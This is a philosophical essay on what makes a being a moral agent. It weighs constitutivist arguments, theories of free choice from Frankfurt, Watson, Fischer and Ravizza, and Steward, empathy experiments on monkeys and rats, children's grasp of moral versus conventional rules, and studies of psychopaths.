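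If constitutivists define agency broadly enough to include dogs, then any moral requirements that follow from being an agent apply to dogs, and on a definition as broad as minimal agency, they apply to bacteria too. If constitutivists define agency narrowly enough to exclude dogs, they do so by requiring abilities such as reflecting on one's desires and choosing one's principles, which are close to those Himma says a moral agent needs. They may then have shown only that moral agents are subject to moral requirements, which was not in dispute.

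Walden describes a related charge, that constitutivists equivocate. On this charge, they mean agency in general when they say that nobody can escape it, but derive their requirements from a special kind of agency that might be optional. Walden points out that this charge can only be made against one argument at a time, so a better argument might avoid the mistake even if every existing one makes it.

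Michael Smith's argument seems the most likely to apply to dogs. The causal theory requires only beliefs and desires for agency, and a realist would say that a dog probably has both. An ideal dog would then want not to interfere with anyone's thinking, so an ordinary dog would have a reason not to bark at people who are trying to concentrate. Smith could avoid this by restricting the argument to agents who believe things *for reasons* and can assess those reasons, but that would be a more demanding kind of agency. Gewirth's argument also needs a more demanding kind. A dog has a purpose when it digs, but it has no views about rights, so it can't contradict itself by denying them to others.

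Korsgaard openly relies on the thicker kind of agency, since she counts dogs as agents but derives morality only from the agency of beings who can choose their principles. Her best defence against the charge of triviality is that the ability to choose principles isn't itself a moral one. People use it to decide whether to have another drink or change careers, which doesn't require a concept of wrongness. If moral requirements followed from this ability, we would learn something by deriving them, just as we do by proving that a triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees, although the definition of a triangle mentions only three straight sides.

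She can also answer the charge of equivocation if reflective agency is inescapable for *us*. Walden recounts Kant's story of the first human being to choose something against instinct, who then faced endless possible objects of desire and could not return to a life ruled by instinct. The story is conjecture, but it illustrates a good point. An adult who decided to follow her instincts from now on would be adopting a principle, which a dog doesn't do when it follows its instincts.

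A constitutivist can escape the dilemma if the derivation works, but Korsgaard's derivation depends on the doubtful claim that reasons are public. Her 2024 paper on Kant suggests a further difficulty. Kant first tried to derive morality from freedom and later derived freedom from morality. Korsgaard says that the later argument is closer to the truth, although she thinks we need elements of both. If we have to recognise moral requirements before we can understand our own freedom, the idea of a free agent may not be as independent of morality as her answer to the triviality charge requires.

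Other constitutivists have changed the account of agency they start from or the morality they try to derive from it. Leffler argues that Korsgaard, Smith and other leading constitutivists rely on implausible assumptions about agency. Leffler's own version starts from beliefs, desires and taking the means to one's ends, and concludes that an *ideal* agent's desires give us reason to cooperate with other cooperative agents, so that each of us can get more of what we want. This morality is more modest and perhaps easier to derive, but it doesn't seem to explain what we owe to a newborn, who can't cooperate with anybody. Walden suggests that agency may be like art, in that what counts as agency is always open to dispute. Walden thinks this undermines traditional constitutivism but leaves room for a new form of it. If Walden is right about agency, we also couldn't settle whether dogs have duties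 by appealing to the correct definition of an agent.

If Korsgaard's derivation works, some people whom Himma would exclude are moral agents, though dogs are still agents without being moral agents. Imagine a woman who plans her life carefully but has never acquired the concept of wrongness. On Himma's account she has no duties, because she lacks one of the necessary capacities, while on Korsgaard's she is bound by the categorical imperative because she chooses her principles.

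JoJo is bound for the same reason, as we wanted. But a requirement that comes from his own agency doesn't by itself entitle anyone else to blame him for breaking it. If the fourth step of Gewirth's argument were sound, JoJo's prisoners would also have rights against him and could demand that he respect those rights.

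## Free choice as the mark of a moral agent

Korsgaard thinks morality binds people because they can choose their principles. Himma also makes free choice a condition of moral agency. Suppose Ada injects Ben with the drug from Himma's example, which causes a rage he cannot resist, and Ben punches a colleague for joking about his shoes.

### What the drug takes away

Ben's anger is about the colleague and his joke, so it is an intentional state, and it causes the punch. By Himma's own definition of an agent, Ben seems to have acted. He may even have stepped round a desk to aim better, unlike someone having a seizure, who doesn't direct his movements.

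But Himma explains why Ben isn't free by saying that something other than Ben directly caused his behaviour. If the drug was the direct cause, then the anger wasn't, and we lose our reason for calling the punch an act. If the anger was the direct cause, and the drug caused only the anger, then Ben meets Himma's minimum for free choice. It would be better to rely on Himma's other remark, that Ben is helpless to resist. He would be just as helpless if a brain tumour, rather than an injection, had made him angry.

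Buckareff, in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, argues that some kinds of interference undermine a person's agency as well as their freedom. In an example from Christopher Peacocke, a neurophysiologist knows what a man intends to do and decides to produce exactly the nerve impulses needed to carry it out. The man's arm moves as he intended, but whether it moves is up to the neurophysiologist, so it is doubtful that the man moved it. Buckareff thinks the same doubt applies when other people guarantee someone's decision by intervening directly in his brain. Ben's case seems different, because Ada has made him furious but isn't operating his arm or carrying out anything he already intended. He seems to have acted, though not freely.

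The example shows that Ben isn't to blame for this punch, but not that he stopped being a moral agent while drugged. Like a sleeping adult, he seems to have kept the capacity for free choice but been unable to use it. So the drug's effect looks more like an excuse, or at most a very short exemption, than a loss of moral agency.

Himma can still derive his condition from the example. A being that could never resist any impulse would have Ben's defence for everything it did. Nobody could fairly blame it for anything, so it couldn't be a moral agent in Himma's sense. The argument is good, but to apply it we need to know what Ben lacks. If being able to resist an impulse were enough for freedom, a well-trained dog that can leave a sausage alone would be free.

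### Caring which desire wins

In 1971 Harry Frankfurt argued that the ability to form desires about one's own desires distinguishes persons from other agents. Someone who wants to send a furious email, for example, may also wish that they didn't want to. Wanting to send the email is a *first-order* desire, and wishing not to want to is a *second-order* desire. Frankfurt calls a second-order desire a second-order *volition* if it is about which desire should move one to act. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for heroin, to understand her patients, without wanting the craving to make her take any. Her wish to feel it is a second-order desire but not a second-order volition.

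Frankfurt calls an agent without second-order volitions a *wanton*. He imagines two men with the same physical addiction, both of whom always give in to it. One hates being an addict. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, but he wants to act on the desire to refrain, so he feels defeated when he takes the drug. The other man, a wanton, may have the same two desires but doesn't care which is stronger.

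Both men act. The wanton may even be good at planning, since Frankfurt allows that a wanton can deliberate about how to get what he wants, but he never considers whether to want it. Frankfurt also counts as wantons very young children, all other animals that have desires, and perhaps some adults. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a reading on which Frankfurt accepts the causal theory as an account of what all these agents do, and adds a further layer to explain what is special about persons.

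Frankfurt's test for being a person comes close to Himma's distinction between people and dogs, but it doesn't quite pick out moral agents. Frankfurt says that second-order volitions needn't be moral and can even be capricious. A vain man who wants to be moved by his desire to diet rather than his desire for cake is a person by this test, even if he has never had a moral thought.

Frankfurt also denies that responsibility requires free will, which for him means being free to have the will one wants. Frankfurt's third addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to revive it if it faded. His will isn't free, because he would take the drug whatever he wanted his will to be. But he takes it *freely*, because he is glad to act on his desire for it, and Frankfurt thinks he may be responsible for taking it.

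Ben resembles the unwilling addict if he hates his anger even as he throws the punch. A stronger drug might also have made him want his anger to move him to act. He would then resemble the willing addict, but it would be strange if a stronger drug made him more responsible. Frankfurt accepts that other people can be responsible for a person's will without this making that person any less responsible for what he does. This is more plausible when the will comes from a strict upbringing than when it comes from an injected drug.

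In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) objected that a second-order volition is only one more desire. The unwilling addict wants the drug, wants to refrain, and wants the desire to refrain to win. The wanton has only the first two desires, but Watson asked why the third should be any more the addict's own than the others. The addict might not care whether this third desire wins, in which case he is a wanton about his second-order desires. Adding a third-order desire would only raise the same question.

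Frankfurt had seen the problem, and thought that a person can end the series of higher-order desires by committing himself decisively to one of his desires. Watson replies that this is arbitrary if it means only that the person refuses to consider any higher orders. If the commitment is what matters, the person could commit himself directly to a course of action without needing the higher orders. People deciding what to do usually ask what is worth doing, not which of their desires they would like to be moved by.

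Watson's objection seems right. He instead distinguishes desiring something from *valuing* it. A squash player suffering a humiliating defeat wants to smash his racquet into his opponent's face. He sees no value at all in doing so, not even some value that is outweighed by the reasons against it. On Watson's view, free agents can turn their values into action, and someone acts unfreely when a desire prevents this. Animals, as we normally think of them, have appetites but no values for their appetites to conflict with.

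But Watson admits that this distinction doesn't separate compulsion from ordinary weakness of will. A kleptomaniac who steals a pen and a man who calls in sick to watch the cricket may both be doing what they think they shouldn't. We blame the cricket fan because he could have gone to work, but Watson's distinction doesn't explain what "could" means here.

### A shoplifter in changed circumstances

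One way to find out what someone could have done is to ask what she would have done if her reasons had been different. In *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, Fischer and Ravizza (2012) say that a person has *guidance control* of an act if it comes from her own reasons-responsive mechanism. A mechanism is the process that leads to the act, such as ordinary deliberation.

Some philosophers judge responsibility by looking at the process that led to an act, instead of simply asking whether the person could have avoided it. Suppose a man shoots his rival. A surgeon who also wanted the rival dead had secretly put a device in the man's brain that would have given him an irresistible desire to shoot if he had wavered. He didn't waver, so the device did nothing. He couldn't have avoided shooting his rival, yet he seems as responsible as any other murderer. Examples like this, which come from Frankfurt,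 suggest that we should examine the deliberation that led to the shot and ignore the device.

Responding to reasons involves recognising them (*receptivity*) and choosing in accordance with the reasons one recognises (*reactivity*). Imagine three people who each steal a scarf from a shop. We keep each person's way of making decisions the same and change the circumstances. In every row of the table there is a good enough reason to leave the scarf.

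| What we change | Ordinary thief | Strange thief | Compulsive thief |
|---|---|---|---|
| A guard is watching | Sees the reason, leaves the scarf | Sees no reason, steals it | Sees the reason, steals it |
| The assistant will have to pay for the scarf | Sees the reason, steals it | Sees no reason, steals it | Sees the reason, steals it |
| The fine is certain and is £100 | Sees the reason, leaves the scarf | Sees the reason, leaves the scarf | Sees the reason, steals it |
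| The fine is certain and is £200 | Sees the reason, leaves the scarf | Sees no reason, steals it | Sees the reason, steals it |

A person with *strong* responsiveness would recognise and follow every sufficient reason to do otherwise. If responsibility required this, everyone who knowingly did wrong would be excused. An ordinary thief, for example, would escape blame because she steals even when the shop assistant will have to pay, although that is something to blame her for.

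*Weak* responsiveness requires only that the person would, in some circumstance, recognise a sufficient reason and act on it. A thief who would be deterred by a £100 fine, but doesn't see a £200 fine as a reason not to steal, meets this requirement even though he hardly understands what a fine is. Fischer and Ravizza call this the problem of strange patterns, according to *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility*.

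They settle on *moderate* responsiveness. Their book *Responsibility and Control* explains that this standard demands more of a person's recognition of reasons than of her reactions to them. She must recognise reasons in a regular and intelligible pattern, but she need only be such that she would act on a sufficient reason in at least one circumstance. The ordinary thief meets this standard, but the strange thief fails because there are reasons he can't recognise, and the compulsive thief fails because no reason he recognises would change what he does. Ben also fails if he would have thrown the punch even in front of a policeman, or with his own daughter standing in the way.

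The weak requirement on reactions is the least convincing part of this account. Suppose the compulsive thief would drop the scarf and run if the shop caught fire. He then meets the requirement, because he would react to one sufficient reason, but that doesn't seem to make him any more able to leave the scarf because a guard is watching. It seems more plausible that he is slightly responsible, since circumstances would have to be very different before he reacted. Responsibility would then come in degrees, and nobody would have to find the exact point at which a compulsion becomes an excuse.

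A trained dog also responds fairly well to changed circumstances. It regularly leaves the sausage while its owner is in the room and takes it when the owner leaves. The ordinary thief can respond to many more reasons, including the moral reason that the assistant will suffer. But then she differs from the dog mainly in what she can understand, which belongs to Himma's other capacity, knowing right from wrong.

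### Whether every agent is free

Helen Steward thinks that acting always involves some freedom. When a cat stalks a mouse across a lawn, it is up to the cat which side of a flowerpot it passes, how fast it moves and when it stops to look. Steward calls this a *two-way power*, a power to make a particular movement or not. An agent using this power settles, at the time of acting, what its body will do.

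*Determinism* is the view that the facts at any one time, together with the laws of nature, settle everything that happens afterwards. Steward argues that if determinism were true, the cat would have nothing left to settle, so its legs would move but it wouldn't have acted. She worries that there would be no agents to blame, whereas philosophers usually worry that determinism would make blame unfair.

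Steward allows that instinct may make it impossible for the cat to ignore the mouse. A mother whose children are in a burning house may also be unable to stay outside, but it is still up to her whether she runs to the front door or the back. Ben can't help hitting his colleague, but he might have used his other fist, so Steward can agree that he acts.

If Steward is right, Himma's requirement of free choice adds nothing to his requirement of agency, unless he means something more demanding by "free". A cat has two-way powers, yet Steward agrees with nearly everybody else that cats aren't morally responsible. She attributes this to their lack of understanding, and perhaps also to the strength of their instincts, but she thinks the freedom of people and that of the higher animals differ only in degree.

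Fischer and Derk Pereboom would object that such small alternatives don't matter to responsibility. They think an alternative matters only if it helps explain why someone is responsible, and Ben's choice of fist doesn't. Steward replies that the alternatives matter because nobody acts without them, and that they needn't also make blame fair. The reply is reasonable, but it means that fair blame may require a further kind of freedom, which is the kind Himma needs.

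The claim that acting is incompatible with determinism is more doubtful. Steward accepts that physicists might show that determinism is true, and says she would then have to withdraw her claim about agency. She seems more confident that cats chase mice than that chasing a mouse requires an open future. A causal theorist can say that the cat's route is up to the cat because it depends on what the cat sees and wants, which could be true in a deterministic world. Cats would be free in this sense too, so Himma would still need a more demanding criterion to distinguish moral agents from other agents.

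### If nobody is free

Sceptics about free will accept that people deliberate, act and respond to reasons, but deny that anyone has the freedom needed to deserve blame. Buckareff sets out Pereboom's argument in order to answer it. The argument uses four versions of a murder. In each, Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons and satisfies both Frankfurt's conditions and Fischer and Ravizza's.

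1. Just before Plum starts to deliberate, neuroscientists press a button that makes his reasoning selfish enough to ensure that he decides to kill.
2. Neuroscientists created Plum and programmed him to reason selfishly much of the time, but they don't interfere afterwards.
3. Plum's rigorous training at home and in his community made him reason in this way.
4. Plum is an ordinary man in a deterministic world.

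Pereboom thinks that Plum clearly isn't responsible in the first case, and that no difference between one case and the next is big enough to make him responsible. If so, Plum isn't responsible in the fourth case either, and neither is anyone else whose decisions have causes of this kind.

Buckareff answers that Plum doesn't exercise intentional agency in the first case, so we can't learn from it about people who do. Fischer, as Pereboom reports in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, answers that the mechanism isn't Plum's own when someone manipulates him directly. The same answer would excuse Ben even after the more thorough drug. But a sceptic could start from the second case, in which nobody interferes once Plum exists. Fischer thinks Plum can be responsible there. Opinions about that case are much less firm, and anyone sure that ordinary murderers deserve blame could argue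 in the opposite direction, from the fourth case to the second.

Galen Strawson argues that nobody is truly responsible for their acts, whether or not determinism is true. People act as they do because of how they are, so to be truly responsible for their acts they would have to be responsible for how they are, and nobody creates their own character from nothing. Steward is inclined to look for a kind of responsibility that creatures like us could have. This seems sensible, though a sceptic will say that such responsibility wouldn't justify making people suffer for what they did.

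Suppose the sceptics are right. The ordinary thief is still an agent, because she wanted the scarf and took it. (She isn't an agent if determinism is true and Steward is right about agency.) But on Himma's account she is not a moral agent, since she can't choose freely in the required sense. He also holds that moral standards apply only to moral agents, so she had no duty not to steal and Plum had no duty not to kill. Scepticism about free will would then rule out wrongdoing as well as blame.

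A sceptic can avoid this by saying that something can have duties without being accountable. Adults would then have duties because they can recognise moral requirements and act on them, and dogs would have none. Moral agents would still differ from other agents in being bound by duties, but not in being able to deserve blame. Part of accountability could also survive, since the shopkeeper could still demand that the thief explain herself and give the scarf back, even if the thief didn't deserve to suffer for taking it.

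The principle that "ought implies can" creates a problem for sceptics who think determinism leaves nobody able to do otherwise. If the thief couldn't have left the scarf, she had no duty to leave it. The same goes for everyone else who ever did wrong, so people would have only the duties they fulfil. Fischer has a similar problem, because he thinks determinism rules out the ability to do otherwise but not responsibility. He may have to blame people for failing to do what they had no duty to do.

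Both of them need a weaker sense of "can". The thief would have left the scarf if a guard had been watching. That seems enough to say that she could have left it, and so had a duty to, though a sceptic can add that it isn't enough for blame. A prisoner in a locked cell, by contrast, couldn't have reached a drowning child whatever reasons he had. The compulsive thief would have taken the scarf even with a guard beside him, so he may have had no duty to leave it once he was in the shop. He may still have had a duty to stay out of shops.

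## Moral understanding in animals, children and psychopaths

Himma's second capacity, knowing right from wrong, should separate an ordinary shoplifter from a dog that leaves a sausage alone. The shoplifter can see that the shop assistant will have to pay for the scarf she steals, even though this doesn't stop her, while the dog is probably thinking only of its owner. But some animals seem to go hungry or take trouble for another animal's sake, and some adults who know all the moral rules seem to care about nobody. Children start out more like the dog and grow into people who can be held responsible for what they do.

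### Monkeys that went hungry

Masserman, Wechkin and Terris (1964), in *"Altruistic" Behavior in Rhesus Monkeys*, trained monkeys to get food by pulling one of two chains, depending on the colour of a light. They then put a second monkey behind a one-way mirror, where the first could see it, and wired one of the chains so that pulling it still brought food but also gave the second monkey an electric shock.

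Ten of the 15 monkeys came to prefer the harmless chain. Two of the others stopped pulling either chain after seeing the shock, one for five days and the other for twelve. Age, sex and rank made little difference. A monkey was more likely to avoid shocking another if the two had shared a cage, or if it had been shocked itself.

The original title sensibly puts "Altruistic" in quotation marks. The monkeys may have found it unpleasant to watch another monkey in pain without being concerned for it, just as a man may get up at night to silence a car alarm without thinking of the car's owner. The effect of earlier shocks fits either explanation, since a monkey that has felt the shock may better understand what the other is feeling, or may just have learned to fear anything connected with shocks. Giving the monkeys a blind to lower would have helped distinguish the two explanations. A monkey that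 lowered the blind and went on eating would have wanted only to avoid the sight.

Later work on macaques is mixed. Ballesta and Duhamel (2015), in *Rudimentary empathy in macaques’ social decision-making*, gave monkeys choices with pleasant and unpleasant results for themselves and for a partner, and concluded that macaques have some concept of their peers' well-being. *Impact of internal and external factors on prosocial choices in rhesus macaques* reports that monkeys who had to choose between a reward for themselves and a reward for their partner always took their own. These results are compatible, since many people who would never harm a stranger also wouldn't give up something of their own to benefit one.

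Hernandez-Lallement, Attah and colleagues (2020), in *Harm to Others Acts as a Negative Reinforcer in Rats*, ran a similar test on rats with two levers. Many rats used their preferred lever less once it shocked a neighbour. They still avoided it when it gave twice as much food as the other lever, but not when it gave three times as much. This doesn't show that the rats were indifferent to their neighbours, since most people would also accept some harm to others for a large enough reward. But as the title suggests, the experiment shows only that rats will work to avoid a neighbour being shocked, possibly because of how it makes *them* feel.

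### Rats and trapped cagemates

Ending harm that somebody else has caused is different from avoiding harm. In *Helping a cagemate in need*, Ben-Ami Bartal, Decety and Mason (2011) put a rat in an arena with its cagemate shut inside a plastic tube. The free rat could open the tube by pushing its door over, but nobody had trained it to do this or rewarded it for doing so. By the end of 12 daily sessions, 23 of the 30 free rats were regularly opening the door within minutes.

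Other rats were given an empty tube, a tube containing a toy rat, or an empty tube with another rat behind a perforated screen. Only 5 of these 40 rats came to open the tube regularly, so having a rat trapped inside clearly made the free rats more likely to open it. But a free rat might have acted out of concern for its cagemate, to relieve distress it had caught from the cagemate, or to gain company.

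To test whether rats free a trapped cagemate for company, Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues changed the arena so that the trapped rat could escape only into a separate space. Nine rats that already knew how to open the door kept opening it for a cagemate over several weeks, but stopped when the tube was empty. In another test, rats faced two tubes, one holding a cagemate and the other five chocolate chips. They opened both equally quickly, and in about half of the trials the freed rat got some of the chocolate.

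Nugroho, Kusrohmaniah and colleagues (2024) were not convinced. In *No evidence tube entrapment distresses rodents in typical empathy tests*, they point to two later studies in which rats without earlier practice did not keep opening the door when doing so sent the trapped rat further away. The nine rats may therefore have learned to open the door for company and then continued partly from habit.

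However, in *Dissociating neural circuits of social and prosocial reward in rat helping behavior*, Ruzal, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2026) started with rats that had not practised and kept each pair apart after the door opened. Five of eight rats became regular openers for a cagemate, four of eight for a stranger of another strain, and none of eight for an empty tube. In a second group, 31 of 56 became regular openers. When the researchers suppressed activity in the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system, rats became less friendly to each other but still opened the door. The divider was clear and had holes in it, so the rats still had some contact. Ben-Ami Bartal was also one of the researchers, so a replication by another laboratory would be useful. Still, a wish for company now seems unlikely to fully explain why rats open the door.

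Concern for another is harder to distinguish from a wish to relieve one's own distress. In *Anxiolytic Treatment Impairs Helping Behavior in Rats*, Ben-Ami Bartal, Shan and colleagues (2016) gave free rats midazolam, a drug that reduces anxiety. These rats mostly left their cagemates in the tube, though they readily opened a tube of chocolate. Perhaps they didn't help because they had no distress to relieve. But such drugs can also reduce the release of oxytocin, a hormone that matters for social behaviour, so midazolam might have reduced the rats' interest in company. The chocolate test would not have revealed this. Yet among undrugged rats, those with the strongest stress response to a trapped cagemate helped least. Too much distress may interfere with helping, as it does when people panic.

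Nugroho and colleagues doubt that the trapped rats felt any distress for other rats to catch. They locked rats in a tube for most of four sessions, then left it open for a fifth. The rats spent more time in and near the tube than chance would predict, perhaps because rats are burrowing animals and may like tubes. This is a real difficulty for the empathy reading, but the rats may well have hated being locked in, just as someone can hate being stuck in a lift and still use it again.

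The two remaining readings may also overlap. *Alteration of empathy-related behaviors in two strains of mice* suggests that anxiety about a cagemate's distress and a wish to end it are parts of empathy, not alternatives to it. In *Animal empathy reconsidered*, Newen, Griem and colleagues (2026) conclude that rats have some variant of empathy, though not the full human kind, and doubt that further experiments will show they have either full human empathy or none. None of the readings requires a rat to think it would be wrong to leave its cagemate in the tube.

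### Moral subjects

Mark Rowlands thinks that an animal can act for a moral reason without thinking of it as one. In *Can Animals Be Moral?* (2012) he calls a being that sometimes acts for moral reasons a *moral subject*. A moral agent, in his sense, must also be responsible for what it does, and he doesn't claim that animals are responsible in this way.

Rowlands's argument starts from emotions. A dog's fear of a snake is misplaced unless the snake is dangerous, even if the dog has no concept of danger. Similarly, Rowlands calls an emotion *morally laden* if it is misplaced unless some moral claim is true. If a rat is distressed *about* its cagemate's suffering, its distress is misplaced unless the suffering is bad, but the rat needn't be able to think that it is bad. Rowlands says that an animal moved to help by such an emotion helps for a moral reason.

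For an animal to be a moral subject, its emotion has to be about the other animal's trouble. Distress that spreads automatically from one rat to another might not be about anything, so the experiments haven't settled whether rats are moral subjects. A chimpanzee that puts an arm around the loser of a fight is perhaps a better candidate.

Kantians object that nobody acts for a moral reason unless they can scrutinise that reason. In Korsgaard's example, an ape shares its food but can't ask whether it ought to. On this view, the ape's sympathy just happens to it, as hunger does, and moves it whether or not there is a good reason to help.

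Rowlands replies that scrutiny doesn't supply the missing control. When a woman assesses her sympathy, her assessment is one more mental event. If she couldn't control the sympathy, it is unclear why she could control the assessment. Watson raised much the same objection to Frankfurt's higher-order desires, and it is a good one here too.

But scrutiny can also correct mistakes. Ben-Ami Bartal, Rodgers and colleagues (2014), in *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience*, found that rats freed strangers of their own strain but not strangers of another strain, unless they had lived with a rat of that strain. People have similar biases. A nurse who notices that she is quicker to comfort patients from her own town can ask whether that is fair and try to change. Living with a new cagemate can widen a rat's sympathy, but the rat can't judge that its sympathy ought to be wider.

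So there is no obvious reason to deny that an animal could be a moral subject. But a rat can't follow a moral standard when its sympathies go wrong. Dogs and rats could therefore sometimes act well, in Rowlands's sense, and still have no duties.

### If the teacher said it was all right

A small child who says that hitting is wrong may mean only that grown-ups forbid it. In the 1970s, Elliot Turiel and his colleagues began to test this by asking children whether an act would still be wrong without a rule against it, or if an authority allowed it. An act that would still be wrong, such as hitting, is a *moral* transgression, while one that would then be fine, such as eating with one's fingers, is a *conventional* transgression. Children who see the difference also tend to explain the two differently, saying that hitting hurts and that eating with one's fingers is against the rules.

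Children learn early to distinguish acts that would be wrong even without a rule from acts that are wrong only because of one. In 1981 Judith Smetana showed 44 children, most of them three or four years old, pictures of misbehaviour at nursery school. They were more likely to say that hitting or taking another child's toy would be wrong without a rule than to say the same of, for example, not sitting in the right place. In a 1990 study by Smetana and Judith Braeges, children of about two didn't yet make the distinction. Shortly before they turned three, they began to say that hitting would be wrong in other places too, and by about three and a half they made the distinction in several ways.

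Donna Weston and Turiel (1980) told children between five and eleven about one school that let pupils hit each other and another that let them take off their clothes. Most thought that a school could allow nakedness but not hitting. Larry Nucci asked Amish and Mennonite children a similar question about God's rules. Most said that working on a Sunday would be all right if God had made no rule against it, but that hitting would be wrong even without such a rule.

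Semler suggests that having moral concepts plausibly requires at least being able to distinguish moral norms from conventional ones. If so, children meet one of the requirements well before they start school. Dogs can't take the test for this ability, because it consists of questions about what would be true if the rules were different.

The test is an imperfect measure of moral understanding. Daniel Kelly, Stephen Stich and colleagues (2007) asked adults about a ship's officer who whips a drunken sailor. Many more people accepted the whipping when the story was set three hundred years ago, when whipping was legal and customary, than when it was set today. By Turiel's standard, these people were treating a whipping as a breach of convention, yet nobody would conclude that they didn't know right from wrong. They may have thought that the sailor had accepted the risk, or that the officer couldn't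 have known better.

### Growing into accountability

A four-year-old who passes the test is still not accountable as an adult is, because there is a lot that she doesn't yet understand. Jean Piaget told children about a boy who accidentally broke 15 cups when he opened a door, and another who broke one cup while he was trying to steal some jam. Younger children often thought the first boy was naughtier because he had broken more cups. Someone who thinks like this knows that breaking things is bad but has a poor grasp of what people deserve blame for. (Later researchers have found that young children do take account of intentions if the stories are simpler.)

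In a 1988 study, Gertrud Nunner-Winkler and Beate Sodian told children about a child who steals another's sweets. Even four-year-olds knew this was wrong, but most of them expected the thief to feel good because he had got what he wanted. Most eight-year-olds expected him to feel bad. Children seem to learn that an act is wrong some years before they expect that knowledge to matter much to the wrongdoer, although the younger children may just have been thinking about the sweets.

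As they grow, children also get better at foreseeing the consequences of their actions and at stopping themselves. A parent who asks a four-year-old to say sorry for biting someone, but asks a ten-year-old to explain why he lied and to put things right, is responding to a real difference between the two children.

### Psychopaths and the same test

Psychologists usually identify psychopaths using Robert Hare's checklist, which scores people on traits such as callousness, lack of remorse, glib charm and impulsiveness. Psychopaths aren't deluded, and many can argue well, so if they turned out not to know right from wrong, it would be because they lacked something that most four-year-olds have.

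In *A cognitive developmental approach to morality* (1995), James Blair tested whether psychopaths distinguish moral wrongs from breaches of convention. He told ten psychopaths and ten other inmates of British high-security hospitals about children who hit someone or smashed a piano, and about others who talked in class or left the room without permission. He asked whether each act was wrong, how serious it was, and whether it would be all right if the teacher allowed it. The other inmates distinguished the two kinds of act, but the psychopaths largely did not. The psychopaths were also less likely to mention the victim's welfare when explaining why an act was wrong.

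Blair had predicted that the psychopaths would treat hitting like talking in class, as wrong only because of the rule. Instead, they tended to say that both would be wrong even with the teacher's permission. Blair suggested that they may have wanted to show how well they had learned the rules, since they hoped to be released. If so, their answers are poor evidence of what they understood.

Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can Psychopathic Offenders Discern Moral Wrongs?*, changed the method to deal with this problem. They gave 109 prisoners, with high and low psychopathy scores, a list of transgressions and asked them to identify the half that were moral ones, which would be wrong even if no rule or convention forbade them. Because the prisoners were told that only half were moral transgressions, calling everything seriously wrong would no longer help, as half their answers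 would be incorrect.

A prisoner's total psychopathy score didn't predict how well he did. Some components of the score were related to worse performance, and so was lower intelligence. Aharoni and colleagues concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to say that psychopaths can't know what is morally wrong.

This is a much larger study with a better method, and it undermines Blair's result. But the task was also easier, because the prisoners knew how many acts of each kind to look for. More importantly, someone could sort the list correctly just by knowing what *other people* consider moral, as an atheist who has read enough theology can sort sins into mortal and venial ones. So we can't tell from the prisoners' answers whether they saw anything wrong with the moral transgressions.

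### Bad moral agents or not moral agents

A psychopath might persuade a widow to hand over her savings, spend them, and feel nothing when she has to sell her house. Semler points out that such a person might understand moral concepts and apply them correctly but choose to ignore them, or lack the motivation to follow them, which would make him a bad moral agent. Or he might not be a moral agent at all, because he can't really grasp why what he did is wrong.

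On the first reading, the widow can blame him as she would blame anybody else, and perhaps more, since he felt no inclination to spare her. He also meets Himma's conditions if he chose freely, since Himma doesn't require a moral agent to care.

On the second reading, he is exempt. We could still lock him up to protect other widows, but this would be more like quarantine than punishment. On Shoemaker's account, disdain for him might still be appropriate, but anger would not be if he can't feel what he did to her.

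Neil Levy defends a position in between. A psychopath knows that fraud is illegal and that people object to it, so he differs from someone who doesn't know he is breaking a rule. But if he sees fraud only as a breach of the rules, he hasn't knowingly done the serious moral wrong that an ordinary swindler does, and he deserves less blame. Matthew Talbert replies that the psychopath still treats his victim's loss as no reason to stop, and that this is contempt, or close enough to it for the victim to resent, whether or not he could have learned better.

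Talbert is right that the widow's resentment makes sense, but as with JoJo, this doesn't settle whether the man deserves to suffer. The first reading fits the prison study better, at least for most people with high scores. Those scores are a matter of degree, so it would be surprising if everybody above a certain number were in a different moral category from everybody below it. But we should be careful, because psychopaths in the studies were asked to label wrongs, and the second reading is about whether they can take a wrong as a reason.

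In Semler's example, Aleks can get home quickly by a path on which he will injure a bystander, or slowly by another path. He might notice the possible injury, and even classify it as morally relevant, without counting it against taking the quicker path. Someone who could classify the injury this way but could never count it against anything would lack part of moral understanding. We don't know how many psychopaths are like that, if any.

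### How much understanding is enough

Himma's standard is to apply moral rules correctly in clear cases. Someone could perhaps meet it by following a good rulebook without seeing why any of the rules hold. Alison Hills has a more demanding account, on which understanding why something is wrong consists of six abilities, which Semler lists. Take the seller who knows that his car's brakes are failing. If he understands why it would be wrong to keep quiet, then he can:

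1. follow somebody else's explanation of why it would be wrong;
2. explain it in his own words;
3. conclude that keeping quiet would be wrong when he learns that the buyer could be hurt;
4. draw a similar conclusion in a similar case, such as selling a ladder with a cracked rung;
5. give the right reason when somebody tells him that keeping quiet would be wrong;
6. give the right reason in the similar case too.

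Hills uses these abilities to distinguish understanding from knowledge. The seller might *know* that he ought to speak up because his sister, whose judgement he trusts, has told him so. He could then do the right thing about the brakes but not know what to do about the ladder.

Requiring all six abilities for every moral judgement would be too demanding. Semler doubts that most people have a deep understanding of morality, since they often rely on intuition and find their own judgements confusing. Many adults who are sure that it is wrong to mock the dead would struggle to say why, and we don't excuse them if they do it. But the third and fourth abilities seem hard to do without. A person who had to look up every new case, and couldn't see that a cracked ladder is like a bad brake, would have to rely on someone else's guidance more than on their own conscience. Himma's requirement that moral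 agents pick out the relevant facts probably involves similar abilities.

By this standard, the four-year-old does well with hitting, because she can say that it hurts and see that the same is true of pinching. She does badly with the car, since she may have no idea how brakes could matter to anyone. The swindler does well with both, unless he is only repeating explanations he has heard from others. A rat has none of the six abilities, even if it feels sorry for its cagemate.

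Moral agency does not seem to require caring about right and wrong. The swindler may explain perfectly why fraud is wrong and still seem to miss the point, like someone who can explain a joke but has never laughed. But if caring were necessary, people could escape their duties by becoming callous enough. We also blame people for callousness, so it would be strange to excuse them because they were completely callous.

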